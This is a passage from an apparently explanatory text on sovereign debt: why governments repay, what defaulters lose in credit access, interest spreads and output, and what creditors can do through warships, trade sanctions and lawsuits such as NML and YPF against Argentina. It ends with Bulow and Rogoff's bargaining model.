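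The ordinary government behaves well so that people will keep thinking it may be honest. Workers who could earn 1 elsewhere and think the government will pay with probability 0.8 ask for a wage of 1.25. Each worker produces 1.5, so the government can afford to hire them only if they think the probability of payment is at least two-thirds.

Cole and Kehoe study a relationship that ends on a known date, where an ordinary government would certainly cheat in the last period. By their formula, with these numbers and a 1 per cent chance at the start that the government is honest, an ordinary government always pays its workers until the last dozen periods. After that it may cheat in any period, and each wage it pays makes workers more confident that it is honest. If β is 0.9, the bankers can lend the full unit until about four periods before the ordinary government might start to cheat. Over a long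 horizon, even a small belief that the government might be honest keeps an ordinary government paying for nearly the whole time.

The result depends on what people are unsure about. If workers think the government may be the kind that always pays wages, however it treats foreigners, they learn little about their own pay from a default on foreign debt. If they think this likely enough, they keep working after a default, so the government loses nothing by defaulting and bankers do not lend. Cole and Kehoe accept that the same method could justify almost any of the original equilibria if people had other doubts. They also find that doubt alone supports very little debt. Bankers lend tiny amounts at first because a government that had borrowed enough to finance itself would no longer need them. A government they initially distrust ends up hardly better off than if it had no credit.

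In this model a default permanently fixes lenders' view of a government. Cole, Dow and English (1989), in *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt*, assume instead that a government's type can change. Stable governments care about future credit because they expect to stay in office, while unstable ones expect to fall soon and care less. Lenders can see a default, but not which type is in power or when one type replaces another.

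Suppose that each year a stable government has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by an unstable one, and an unstable government has a 15 per cent chance of being replaced by a stable one. After a default, lenders know that the government is unstable. If they learn nothing more, they should put the chance of a stable government at 15 per cent after one year, 27 per cent after two and 62 per cent after eight. Suppose also that they will lend only when that chance is at least 60 per cent, because below that level they would have to charge so much to cover likely defaults that even a stable government would not repay. The country is then shut out for eight years. If both yearly chances doubled, it could borrow again after four.

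Eaton and Gersovitz's theory does not specify how long the exclusion lasts, whereas here its length follows from how quickly governments change. Lenders also need no resolve to maintain the exclusion, because they stay away only while they expect to lose money.

A stable government that inherits a default can regain credit without waiting by paying part of the old debt to show that it is reliable. The payment must be large enough that an unstable government, with little time to enjoy new loans, would not bother to imitate it. Cole and colleagues examined past cases in which defaulters regained credit and found partial repayment in almost all of them. Several American states that defaulted in the nineteenth century had restored their standing within a decade.

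This evidence only partly supports the signalling account, because a simple bargain between debtor and creditors would also end in partial payment. Cole and colleagues answer that such a bargain should be quick, whereas countries have gone without credit for a few years to several decades. But creditors can also be slow to agree for other reasons, such as disputes among themselves.

### Whether this is still reputation

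Bulow and Rogoff counted a trade war set off by a default as a case of their Theorem 2. In the Minneapolis Fed article, Cole and Kehoe treat the same possibility as an exception to Bulow and Rogoff's claim that lending must rest on direct sanctions, and they describe their own model as the counterexample.

The two sides agree about the calculations. In the example with β = 0.8, the government can be trusted to repay up to 1.0, the value to it of keeping its workers' trust. Theorem 2, which limits a debt to the value of the penalties for default, gives the same ceiling if the workers' departure counts as a penalty. Both sides also agree that a country with safe savings will not repay merely to keep its lenders. Bulow and Rogoff wrote in 1988 that they did not deny that reputation has a role in international relations.

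Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "reputation" means. Bulow and Rogoff use it for a borrower's standing with its lenders, and Cole and Kehoe for its standing with everyone. Kletzer and Wright mean only the record of what each party has done, which can matter even if it reveals nothing about how honest the parties are. Cole, Dow and English found this usage unappealing, since it seemed strange to them that lenders should treat a borrower differently because of a history that tells them nothing about the borrower.

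The workers in Cole and Kehoe's example leave to protect themselves, whereas a country that starts a trade war over a default harms its own exporters and consumers, so it may decide against it. Theorem 2 limits the debt that either reaction could support, but it assumes that the reaction will happen.

During the Greek debt crisis, Bulow and Rogoff acknowledged in a World Economic Forum column, *Why do countries repay their debts?* (2015), that wider relationships may help to enforce debts. They credited Cole and Kehoe with considerably extending their analysis of this, but still thought direct punishment might be the more relevant explanation.

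Their account of Greece could support either reputation or direct sanctions as the explanation. They suggested that expulsion from the European Union was perhaps the greatest threat Greeks faced, and that this threat had arguably persuaded creditors to lend Greece far more than it could otherwise have borrowed. Other members might have expelled Greece because they no longer trusted it to keep the Union's rules, or to punish it and warn the next debtor. Creditors did not need to know which motive applied, as long as they believed Greece would repay them to avoid expulsion.

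## What do countries that default lose?

A government tempted to default has to guess how much it would lose each year afterwards, which is x in the condition for a self-enforcing promise. Economists have looked for this loss in the country's access to loans, the interest it pays on later loans and its national output. Their main difficulty is that nobody can observe how the same country would have fared if it had paid. Governments usually default after a fall in export prices, a run on the currency or some other shock that would have hurt the country anyway. A simple comparison of the years before and after a default therefore includes some of the shock's damage in the estimated loss.

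### How long defaulters go without loans

Modern defaulters do borrow again, although Eaton and Gersovitz at first assumed that a defaulter never would. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Borensztein and Panizza, 2008) cites an estimate that countries that defaulted in the 1980s regained access to foreign credit in about four years. Countries that defaulted in the late 1990s regained it almost as soon as they settled with their creditors.

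How long a country waits to borrow again after a default depends on how much its creditors lost. Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, calculated the haircut, the share of a debt's value that creditors lose, in 180 restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. They compared the present value of the new debt with that of the old. The average haircut was 37 per cent, equivalent to replacing payments worth 100 with payments worth 63. Among the 67 restructurings that kept a default settled for at least four years, countries regained access to credit after an average of 2.3 years if the haircut was below 30 per cent and 6.1 years if it was larger.

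Older estimates of this kind probably overstate how long defaulters wait to borrow again. They usually count a country as having regained access only when its total debt to private foreign lenders rises, so a country that borrows from one bank while paying off several others appears to have no access. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, used confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds issued by 120 developing countries between 1970 and 2020, and counted a country as having access once its debt to any single lender rose. By that measure the median defaulter borrowed again nine months after defaulting, compared with 36 months by the older method. More than three-quarters borrowed before reaching a final settlement with their old creditors.

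Ecuador defaulted in 1999, and its total debt to private foreign lenders did not start to rise again until 2005. Yet it obtained bank loans throughout, including large ones led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA in 2003 and 2004.

Some lenders lend to defaulters only to protect their earlier loans. In the 1980s, for example, banks lent Mexico and Argentina the money to pay the interest they owed to those same banks. Graf von Luckner and Horn therefore repeated the calculation, counting only loans from lenders to whom the country owed nothing. The median wait was still only 14 months.

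A country that can find one willing lender may still be unable to borrow as much as before. Within about five years of a default, the number of a country's private foreign creditors fell by roughly half. More than half of defaulters issued no international bond for ten years. Graf von Luckner and Horn compared each lender's new loans to a defaulter with its loans to other clients in the same year, and estimated that default reduced new lending by 53 per cent. The reduction exceeded 80 per cent around the fourth year. Lenders who stayed eventually lent roughly as they had before, but few new ones arrived, and the country's total new credit was still about 75 per cent lower after a decade. Wider changes in world lending may explain part of this decline. The estimates also leave out loans from governments and international organisations, which tend to increase when private lenders withdraw.

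Default also changes who is willing to lend. After its default in 1982, Brazil came to rely on banks that specialised in risky governments, and it did not regain its earlier standing until the early 2000s. This is consistent with each lender drawing its own conclusions from a default and the most cautious ones leaving. Investors can also agree to close a market, which is closer to a direct sanction. In 1827, after Spain tried to list a new bond while in default on its old ones, the London Stock Exchange refused to recognise dealings in new bonds of any foreign government that had not paid what it owed on earlier loans.

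These findings are a problem for the theory that governments repay to keep their access to credit. When Graf von Luckner and Horn put the short exclusion times they found into a standard Eaton-Gersovitz model, the modeled country could sustain hardly any debt and defaulted most of the time.

### What later loans cost

Economists measure the cost of a bad repayment record by the spread, which is how much more interest a government pays than a safe borrower such as the United States Treasury pays. They express it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

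The older studies found that a past default had almost no effect on a country's later borrowing costs. Peter Lindert and Peter Morton reported in 1989 that countries which had defaulted in the nineteenth century or the 1930s paid no more for loans in the 1970s than countries with clean records. Barry Eichengreen and Richard Portes found that a recent default added about 20 basis points to the interest rate on bonds issued in the 1920s, while an earlier default added nothing. Bulow and Rogoff drew on evidence of this kind when they wrote that "debts which are forgiven will be forgotten".

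Studies of this type test whether lenders remember a default for decades, but a government is likely to care more about the next few years. Using data on up to 31 countries from 1997 to 2004, Borensztein and Panizza found that the spread was about 400 basis points higher in the first year after a default ended. It was about 250 higher in the second year, though that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. After that, the effect was small. They also found that only defaults since 1995 were associated with lower credit ratings in 1999–2002.

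Cruces and Trebesch got a similar result for 47 countries between 1993 and 2010 when they treated every default alike. When they accounted for the size of the haircut, however, a 40 per cent haircut was associated with a spread about 270 basis points higher in the first year after the restructuring and about 127 higher in the fourth and fifth. In their strictest test, which controlled for the country's finances, credit rating and political risk, an average haircut made no detectable difference after the first year. But each additional 22 percentage points of haircut was still associated with a spread 161 basis points higher in the sixth and seventh years. Lenders seem to remember severe defaults for longer than mild ones, although this result is based on only 27 restructurings.

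These spreads come from the prices at which investors trade existing bonds. On new bank loans, Graf von Luckner and Horn found an increase of only 30 to 40 basis points three to five years after default. The supply of existing bonds is fixed, so their price falls when investors want to hold fewer of them. A lender can refuse to make a new loan, or the government can decide that the rate is too high. The loans that go ahead are probably the cheaper ones, and their interest rates do not include fees or collateral.

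Even at the higher estimates, the extra interest a government pays after a default is much less than the default saves it. Suppose a country owes foreigners 30 per cent of its yearly output and defaults with a 40 per cent haircut. It saves 12 per cent of output and still owes 18 per cent. If it then paid an extra 270 basis points on all of that remaining debt for seven years, more than Cruces and Trebesch found, the additional interest would total 3.4 per cent of output. Catão and Mano (2015), in *To Pay the Piper*, remark that most governments nevertheless seem to go out of their way to avoid default. If governments are weighing the costs sensibly, most of the cost of default must come from something other than higher interest rates.

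### Lost output

Borensztein and Panizza compared growth in up to 83 countries between 1972 and 2000. After allowing for investment, education, banking crises and other influences, they found that output per person grew 1.2 percentage points more slowly in each year that a country was in default. Growth fell by 2.6 points in the first year of default, and they detected no separate effect in the next three.

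In a working paper, *The Social Costs of Sovereign Default*, Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Reinhart (2024) report much larger and longer losses. They examined 135 defaults between 1828 and 2020, leaving out those that coincided with wars. They compared each defaulter with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of non-defaulting countries from the same region whose output per person had followed a similar path before the default. Three years after default, defaulters' output per person was on average 8.5 per cent below that of their controls, and after ten years it was nearly 20 per cent below. By then defaulters also had five more infant deaths per 1,000 births than their controls, and life expectancy was 1.1 years shorter.

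To test whether chance could explain the gap, Farah-Yacoub and colleagues assigned imaginary defaults to randomly chosen countries and years in a hundred trials. None produced a gap as large, so the gap is very unlikely to be an accident, but this does not prove that defaults caused it. A shock in the year of the default, or just before it, can both reduce output and make the government stop paying. The synthetic control matches the country's earlier path and cannot remove the effect of such a shock.

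The two sets of results are closer than they look. When Farah-Yacoub and colleagues limited their sample to the period that Borensztein and Panizza had studied, growth was 1.3 percentage points a year slower, almost the same as Borensztein and Panizza's estimate. Much of the disagreement is over how long the slowdown lasts. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues cite one study in which output returns to trend after five years and another in which it is still about 10 per cent below trend after eight. They also found that long defaults do far more harm, with growth 2.7 percentage points a year slower over the following decade in cases that took more than six years to resolve.

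The way a government treats its creditors also matters. Trebesch and Zabel (2016), in *The Output Costs of Hard and Soft Sovereign Default*, scored governments from 1 to 10 on their conduct during debt crises between 1980 and 2009, using nine yes-or-no questions such as whether the government suspended all payments, refused to negotiate or threatened to repudiate the debt. They divided 31 crises into a softer and a harder half. In the softer half, output dipped slightly and soon recovered. In the harder half, it fell by about 7 per cent in the first year and was still more than 5 per cent below its earlier level five years after the crisis began. By their estimates, a government that behaved as Argentina did before its 2005 restructuring, rather than as Uruguay did in 2003, would see growth about three percentage points lower in each year of default. They found no lasting effect once a country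 had settled with its creditors.

A collapsing economy might itself push a government into confronting its creditors. Trebesch and Zabel found that past growth did not predict harsh treatment of creditors, but they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Asonuma, Chamon and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Costs of Sovereign Defaults*. Countries that restructured before missing a payment lost less growth, investment and bank lending than those that defaulted first.

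The most convincing evidence that default itself does damage comes from Argentina. In *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, Hébert and Schreger (2017) used American court rulings in a suit by NML Capital, an investment fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds. Each ruling made a new default more or less likely but contained no other news about Argentina's economy, so if Argentine shares moved when a ruling arrived, the change in the likelihood of default was probably the reason. They found that a 10 per cent increase in the probability of default reduced the value of Argentine shares by 6 per cent. In an earlier draft, Hébert and Schreger (2015) estimated that a wholly unexpected default would cut the present value of the country's output growth by between 5.9 and 10.9 per cent.

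This method removes most of the doubt about cause, but it covers only one country, and its estimate for output depends on investors' expectations rather than on what happened. In addition, the default that investors feared would have come from a court order, so part of the loss may reflect legal pressure rather than distrust. Trebesch and Zabel do not try to separate the effects of sanctions and reputation in their data because they consider the effects of reputation very hard to identify.

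### Bad luck and bad faith

Lenders may not regard every default as a broken promise. In 1988 the economists Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck distinguished repudiation from excusable default, which is justified by a country's bad luck. On their view, both sides understand when the loan is made that the country will pay less if it suffers a disaster.

Suppose a safe loan earns 5 per cent, and there is a one in ten chance of a disaster after which the country will pay only 70 per cent of what it owes. A lender breaks even by charging about 8.2 per cent, and the extra 3.2 points are a kind of insurance premium. If the disaster comes and the country pays 70 per cent, the lender has already charged for the loss and has no reason to trust the country less, whereas paying 70 per cent in a good year would be cheating.

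This could explain why the average default raises later interest costs so little. The average penalty across many excusable defaults and a few repudiations will be small even if lenders punish the repudiations severely. Borensztein and Panizza made a rough attempt to separate the two. They used each country's economic condition to predict how likely it was to default, and treated the unpredicted part of default as a measure of unjustified default. Growth was about 1.4 points lower with the predicted part and about 1.0 point lower with the unpredicted part. So default seems to go with slower growth even when a country's circumstances do not explain the default, although the unpredicted part also includes every misfortune the prediction missed.

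In a 2007 book on sovereign debt, the political scientist Michael Tomz developed a broader theory. He argues that lenders judge a government's conduct in light of its circumstances, so the same act can raise or lower its reputation depending on when it happens. Suppose lenders think a government is equally likely to be one that always pays, one that pays only in good times, or one that defaults whenever it owes money. If it pays in a good year, lenders can rule out only the last kind. If it pays in a depression, they know that it always pays. A default in a depression rules out the first kind but leaves an even chance that the government will pay when times improve, whereas a default in a good year shows that it will never pay.

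Tomz tested the theory on historical cases. He found evidence that Argentina kept paying its debts in the 1930s, when most of its neighbours defaulted, to strengthen its reputation. Its finance minister, Alberto Hueyo, said that honouring commitments when others were failing to was "a thousand times more valuable" than doing so in ordinary times. Historians had thought Argentina paid because it feared Britain would cut off its trade.

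Argentina probably gained little from repaying its debts. Borensztein and Panizza note that international lending to Latin America dried up from the 1930s to the 1960s, both for defaulters and for countries that had taken pains to pay. Argentina may have earned the trust of lenders who no longer wanted to lend to anyone in the region. Its ministers could not have known this in the 1930s, so the case can still show that a government acted for the sake of its reputation, even though that reputation turned out to be worth little.

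### The American states

The cleanest historical test comes from the United States, where several states defaulted in the 1840s and some repudiated their debts outright. Foreign creditors had almost no way to retaliate. States did not set their own foreign trade policy, so an embargo against one would have meant a quarrel with the whole country, and the Eleventh Amendment barred foreign citizens from suing a state in federal court.

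The economist William English argued in 1996 that the states that repaid their debts must have done so to protect their reputations. According to Borensztein and Panizza's summary of his findings, states that repudiated their debts lost access to the capital market, and states that repaid could borrow more than those that did not. The loss was not always permanent, as the recoveries that Cole, Dow and English studied show.

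The states that repaid may also have had better prospects, and lenders would have preferred them for that reason alone. English's evidence therefore gives stronger support to his claim about why states repaid than to any estimate of how much a good record was worth.

The evidence from the American states also does not settle the dispute with Bulow and Rogoff. Their proof implies that a state able to save safely would not repay just to keep its access to loans, and an American state could presumably have bought safe assets in New York or London. Perhaps state governments were poor at saving, or worried about what merchants, banks and settlers would infer from a repudiation. Either way, the American states show that a borrower will sometimes repay without any serious threat of sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only sanctions can support lending.

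### How large the loss is and how long it lasts

Whether a default costs a country more than it saves depends mostly on how long output stays low. The country in the earlier example saves 12 per cent of a year's output by defaulting. Its output might then fall by 2.6 per cent, as Borensztein and Panizza's growth estimate for the first year would imply. If output returns to its old path after five years, the loss has a present value of 11.8 per cent of a year's output, almost exactly what the default saved, assuming a discount factor, β, of 0.95 and ignoring later growth. If output never returns to that path, the loss is worth 52 per cent.

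If growth only returns to its normal rate after a default, output stays permanently lower, because the country is growing from a lower starting point. Borensztein and Panizza call the cost of default short-lived because growth soon returns to normal, but they found no burst of faster growth when a country left default. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues estimate larger losses, which add up to more than a year's output over the first decade alone. Even if default itself caused only a quarter of those losses, the country in the example would have done better to pay.

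A soft default seems to do much less economic damage. If output recovers within a year or two, as it did in the milder crises that Trebesch and Zabel studied, the country could gain more than it loses. But a soft default also tends to come with a small haircut, so the government gains less from it.

Politicians who care little about output ten years later still have a reason to avoid default. Borensztein and Panizza found that debt crises have dire consequences for the governments and finance ministers in office at the time. A minister who expects to lose the job may resist a default that would benefit the country or delay one that has become unavoidable.

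## What can creditors do to a state that will not pay?

When states default, creditors have asked their own governments to send warships, hoped that those governments would cut off trade, and gone to court. Under Bulow and Rogoff's Theorem 2, the threat of direct sanctions like these can support a debt only up to the value of the damage they would do, so the strength of the threat depends on how much creditors can destroy or take and how often they succeed.

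### Warships and customs houses

Before the First World War, many poor governments raised much of their money from import duties collected at a few ports. A foreign power that controlled the customs houses could therefore collect a debt directly. The United States did this in the Dominican Republic from 1905, setting aside 55 per cent of the receipts for creditors. Representatives of European bondholders had been collecting several of the Ottoman Empire's taxes since the early 1880s, and Greece accepted a foreign commission's control over part of its revenue in 1898.

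Mitchener and Weidenmier (2010), in *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment*, studied "supersanctions" imposed between 1870 and 1913. These were gunboat diplomacy and "fiscal house arrest", in which foreigners take charge of a defaulter's finances. After a supersanction, a country managed its budget better and spent no additional time in default, and its new bonds were judged far less likely to default when issued. This makes sense, because a government that has lost its customs houses can no longer decide to stop paying. But the great powers chose which defaulters to supersanction, so the method might have worked less well on others.

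The most famous case is Venezuela, whose president, Cipriano Castro, refused to pay foreign claims. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded the country's ports, and two months later Venezuela agreed to hand over 30 per cent of the customs receipts from its two main ports. In 1904 a tribunal at The Hague ruled that the three blockading powers should be paid before other claimants, which rewarded them for using force.

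The European governments that blockaded Venezuela were pressing two kinds of claim. Some of their citizens held unpaid bonds, and others had lost property in Venezuela's civil wars. Tomz argues that the governments acted mainly because of the property claims and that the bondholders' claims were secondary. More broadly, Tomz (2007) found that creditors did not compel borrowers to repay by threatening military retaliation. Schumacher and colleagues note that creditors often asked their governments to intervene, but mostly without success outside a few prominent cases between 1880 and 1913.

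Mitchener and Weidenmier may be right that supersanctions worked, and Tomz may also be right that they did little to deter default. Suppose foreign control would cost a country half a year's output, but only one defaulter in twenty suffers it. The expected loss is then 2.5 per cent of a year's output, far less than the 12 per cent that the country in the earlier example saved by defaulting. The threat would deter a government even less if it thought the warships came for some reason other than default.

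Governments later gave up collecting debts by force. At The Hague in 1907, many of them agreed not to use force to recover contract debts unless the debtor refused arbitration, and the UN Charter has since prohibited the use of force much more generally.

### Lost trade

A creditor country can also make trade harder for a defaulter, for example by no longer insuring its own exporters against non-payment. Rose (2005), in *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts*, looked for such an effect in about fifty years of trade data using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar facts. He dated defaults by debtors' renegotiations with the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. For around fifteen years after a renegotiation, trade between the debtor and its creditors was about 8 per cent a year lower than the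 model predicted, a combined loss of more than a full year's trade.

Trade can fall after a default even if creditors impose no sanctions. A country in default is often in recession and buys less from everyone, and banks that doubt it may stop financing its shipments. José Vicente Martínez and Guido Sandleris reasoned in a 2011 paper that if creditors were deliberately imposing sanctions, trade should fall further with the countries whose lenders lost money than with countries that had lent nothing. They found that defaulters' trade declined, but found no evidence that it declined more with creditors.

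Their result is strong evidence against the idea that creditor governments routinely impose embargoes. It does not rule out a punishment that affects all of a defaulter's trade at once, such as banks agreeing to withhold trade credit. Tomz, however, found little sign that creditors had worked together in this way or used trade sanctions to enforce repayment. Much of the lost trade is therefore probably a side effect of default rather than a punishment.

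### Lawsuits

Creditors have had more success using the courts to stop a defaulter's trade. In the Republic of Congo, a small group with less than $500 million of claims blocked all of the country's oil exports for years, according to Schumacher and colleagues. Few lawsuits do so much damage, but lawsuits have become common in debt crises. Creditors sued in about 5 per cent of restructurings during the 1980s and in 30 to 50 per cent after 2000.

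Much of this increase came from investment funds that specialise in unpaid debt. These funds buy the debt cheaply, refuse the settlement that other creditors accept, and sue for the full amount plus interest. An old legal doctrine called champerty, which forbade buying a claim mainly to sue on it, gave debtor states a defence. American courts rejected that defence in a case over Brazilian debt in the 1990s and in most later cases, and after lobbying by the funds it had effectively disappeared by 2004. About 70 per cent of the funds' suits were still going five years after filing, compared with about 35 per cent of those by other creditors.

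Creditors have tried to seize presidential aircraft, social security funds and Argentine dinosaur fossils on exhibition in Europe, but courts rejected most of these attempts. Schumacher and colleagues counted 158 suits, of which 85 were settled out of court, mostly on secret terms, and only ten ended with a judgment that the state paid in full. Where the terms are known, creditors typically recovered more than the state had first offered. Some made 300 per cent or more, though others got nothing.

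States settle because a lawsuit can interfere with their borrowing. Suppose a state owes $500 million to holdouts, the creditors who refused its restructuring, and then sells $1 billion of new bonds in New York. If the holdouts can seize the proceeds, the state receives only half of what it borrowed but owes all of it, so it has little reason to sell the bonds. If they can instead seize its later interest payments, the new lenders may not get their money, so investors have little reason to buy the bonds.

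Schumacher and colleagues tested this on bonds that developing countries sold abroad between 1980 and 2010. In the table, a country-year is one country in one year, and an attempted seizure means creditors were trying to take the state's assets.

| Situation | Country-years | Share with a new foreign bond |
|---|---|---|
| Neither in default nor recently out of it | 3,220 | 14.2% |
| Any lawsuit under way | 249 | 4.8% |
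| Attempted seizure under way | 140 | 1.4% |
| Within three years of leaving default, no lawsuit | 191 | 17.8% |
| Within three years of leaving default, attempted seizure | 24 | 4.2% |

Between 2000 and 2010, no government sold a bond abroad in a year when it faced such a lawsuit. This is compatible with Graf von Luckner and Horn's finding that defaulters return to credit quickly, because they included loans from banks willing to deal privately with a defaulter.

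The states that creditors sue may have been poor risks anyway. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2015), in *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?*, found that suits are more likely after large haircuts, which lenders seem to remember for longer. In later work, they still found the difference in borrowing after accounting for the size of the haircut. Companies in the same countries kept borrowing abroad during the suits, so a general economic collapse is an unlikely explanation, although lenders might still have trusted the companies more than the government. The last two rows of the table come closest to separating the effect of lawsuits from that of distrust, since all of those states had already settled with most of their creditors, but only 24 country-years involved an attempted seizure.

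### NML Capital against Argentina

NML Capital belongs to Elliott, the fund that collected $71 million from Panama. It held more than $600 million of Argentine bonds at face value and rejected the bond exchanges Argentina offered after its 2001 default. In October 2012, at NML's request, a court in Ghana detained the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine naval training ship, in the port of Tema. Argentina complained to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ordered Ghana in December to release the ship. Warships have immunity in foreign ports, and NML collected nothing from the seizure.

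NML had more success with the *pari passu* clause in its bond contract. Many government bonds contain such a clause (the Latin means "on an equal footing"), which promises that the debt will rank equally with the state's other debts. Elliott had already used one against Peru in September 2000, when it argued that Peru could not pay the creditors who had accepted its restructuring without also paying Elliott. It blocked an interest payment Peru was about to make through the settlement company Euroclear. Peru could refuse Elliott only by defaulting on all its restructured bonds, so it quickly paid about $58 million.

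A New York court accepted the same argument against Argentina in December 2011. In February 2012 it extended its order to everyone who helped process payments on the restructured bonds. That included Bank of New York Mellon, which passed Argentina's money on to the bondholders and, unlike Argentina, could not ignore an American judge. An appeals court upheld the order that October, and in June 2014 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. Argentina could no longer get money to the creditors who had accepted its terms, and in July it defaulted on bonds it was trying to pay.

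The dispute lasted until 2016, when Mauricio Macri's new government settled with the holdouts and agreed to pay large amounts of interest. That April Argentina sold $16.5 billion of bonds abroad. Investors' return within weeks of the settlement suggests that distrust of the country was not all that had kept them away, although the change of government probably reassured them too. The order had let NML block far more money than it could ever have seized, but Argentina still resisted it for four years.

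### The YPF judgment

In 2012 Argentina expropriated 51 per cent of YPF, an oil company controlled by the Spanish firm Repsol. YPF's bylaws promised the other shareholders an offer for their shares if someone took control, but the government did not make one. Two of them, Petersen and Eton Park, sued in New York. Burford Capital, which finances lawsuits for a share of the winnings, had bought the rights to Petersen's claim for €15 million. In 2023 Judge Loretta Preska awarded the plaintiffs $16.1 billion, which grew to more than $18 billion with interest. It was the largest judgment an American court had ever imposed on a state, according to MercoPress' *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed* (2026).

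Burford struggled to collect, despite filing cases around the world. Preska ordered Argentina to give up its YPF shares, but a higher court suspended the order. Mint's *Big win for Argentina* explains that the US Justice Department had opposed the order because it might lead foreign courts to issue similar ones against American assets.

On 27 March 2026 the appeals court overturned the award by two votes to one. Judge Denny Chin wrote of Argentina's "knowing and flagrant violation of the promises it made to foreign investors", but concluded that Argentine law did not allow the claim. The majority held that, under that law, a company's bylaws are not a contract that can support such damages, and that expropriation rules bar claims of this kind. Repsol had instead settled in 2014 for $5 billion, in a deal that also covered other minority shareholders, according to El Cronista's *Caso YPF*.

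The full appeals court declined in June to rehear the case, and Preska has since vacated her judgment. Burford asked the US Supreme Court in October to review the decision. The Court usually accepts about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each term, but the attorneys general of 15 American states and territories support this one, according to Perfil's *Juicio por YPF* (2026). Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December 2026, and the Court had not yet decided whether to take the case. Burford has also begun arbitration at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes.

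Argentina lost to NML and has so far beaten Burford largely because different laws governed its promises. NML's bonds fell under New York law, which Argentina cannot change. YPF's bylaws fell under Argentine law, so the New York courts had to apply rules that Argentina had written. This supports Bulow and Rogoff's point that lenders who rely on legal rights should insist on courts and laws outside the borrower's control.

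### Which states are exposed

Lawsuits are most dangerous for a state that needs foreign markets and cannot easily defend itself in court. Schumacher and colleagues found in 2015 that creditors were more likely to sue open economies and governments with little legal capacity. The median claim was only $12 million, but nine suits against Liberia sought sums equal to 41.6 per cent of its yearly output. Of the 158 suits, 143 were against states in Africa and the Americas and only two against European states, though this partly reflects which countries defaulted.

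A state is also exposed if its exports or payments pass through countries where creditors can sue. Until mid-2017 Venezuela paid its foreign bondholders in full and on time, although its people lacked basic food and medicine and it had defaulted on most other creditors. Press reports attributed this to the government's fear that bondholders would seize its oil shipments and assets abroad. The threat was credible because Venezuela depended on oil exports.

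Other states can avoid such pressure more easily. Governments facing lawsuits shifted their borrowing towards their home markets, where New York judges have little power. This is easier for a country with large domestic savings than for a poor one that depends on foreign money. A state that lends more abroad than it borrows may not need foreign markets at all.

Creditors also depend on the governments of the countries where they sue. In the 1980s Allied Bank won in an American court against Costa Rica, but the US government pressed it to accept the same terms as the other banks. The United States and France both filed briefs supporting Argentina against NML. After 2003 a US-initiated UN Security Council resolution protected Iraq's assets from seizure by creditors, and in 2010 Britain banned suits against poor countries that were receiving official debt relief. Borrowing governments have also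 changed the terms of their bonds. By 2016, about three-quarters of new bonds from emerging markets had stronger collective action clauses, which allow a large majority of bondholders to accept a restructuring on behalf of the rest. These clauses make it harder for a fund to repeat what Elliott did to Peru, but a fund that buys enough of a small bond issue may still be able to block a deal.

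## Will anyone carry out a punishment that also hurts the punisher?

A creditor that sues a state hopes to collect more than it spends on lawyers, so the state has good reason to believe a threat to sue. A government that cuts off trade with an offender also loses its own gains from that trade, so once a promise has been broken, it may prefer to settle or to let other governments do the punishing.

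### Why a threat usually ends in a bargain

Suppose an embargo would cost an offending state $100 million a year and the state imposing it $40 million. A deal would save them a combined $140 million. The offender would be better off paying anything up to $100 million than suffering the embargo, and the other state would be better off accepting almost any offer than imposing it. If both sides understand this, they will settle. The offender may even settle without paying anything, because it may doubt that the other state would spend $40 million just to hurt it.

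Bulow and Rogoff worked out what such a settlement would cost in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*. In their model, a country owes foreign banks more than it will ever pay. It wants to export goods that are worth P times as much abroad as at home. If it ships them without a deal, the banks harass its trade, and it loses a share s of the revenue. The country and the banks take turns making offers while the goods sit in port. Delay costs both sides, because the goods spoil at a yearly rate γ, the country's leaders are impatient at a rate δ, and the banks forgo interest at a rate r. When offers follow each other quickly, the banks receive this share of the export revenue:

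q = min[(γ + δ)/(2γ + δ + r), (P − 1)/P, s]

The country pays the smallest of three amounts. The first is set by bargaining, in which the side that loses less by waiting gets more. The second is what the country gains by selling its goods abroad instead of using them itself, and the third is what it would lose by shipping them without a deal.

Suppose a country exports $1 billion of goods a year, the goods spoil at 10 per cent a year, and the rates of impatience are 14 per cent for the country and 6 per cent for the banks. The goods then lose value through delay at 24 per cent a year for the country and 16 per cent for the banks, so the first term is 0.24/0.40, or 0.6. If the goods are worth five times as much abroad as at home, the second term is 0.8. If the banks could destroy 70 per cent of the revenue, the country would pay them the smallest of the three shares, $600 million a year, to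 avoid losing $700 million. The payment would be no higher if the banks could destroy 80 per cent. But if the interest rate, and with it the banks' rate of impatience, rose to 10 per cent, the payment would fall to $545 million. Bulow and Rogoff thought this might help explain why more countries default when world interest rates rise.

The country pays less than the sanction would cost it only if the sanction would destroy more than half of its export revenue. Bulow and Rogoff assume that the country is more impatient than the banks, which is why it borrowed, so the first term is always above one half. Peruvian officials in the 1980s estimated that evading sanctions after a total default would cost 10 to 15 per cent of the value of trade. At 15 per cent, the country in the example would pay the full $150 million.

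The banks' threat works because they keep some of what they seize. If seizure cost them more than it brought in, the country would know they were bluffing and pay nothing. Kletzer and Wright's renegotiation-proof punishment also depends on the punisher profiting from it. Governments that impose an embargo usually don't profit from it.

Third parties who would be hurt by a punishment may pay to prevent it. A debtor country's trading partners lose when banks disrupt its trade. Bulow and Rogoff argue that debtors and banks can exploit this to extract money from taxpayers in the creditor countries, for example through larger contributions to international lenders or tax breaks for the banks.

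In Bulow and Rogoff's model, the two sides always agree at once because each knows everything about the other. Bulow and Rogoff accept that the model cannot explain delays or breakdowns, such as Argentina's long resistance to NML. Real sanctions probably occur mostly when one side has misjudged how much the other will endure.

### Leaving the punishment to others

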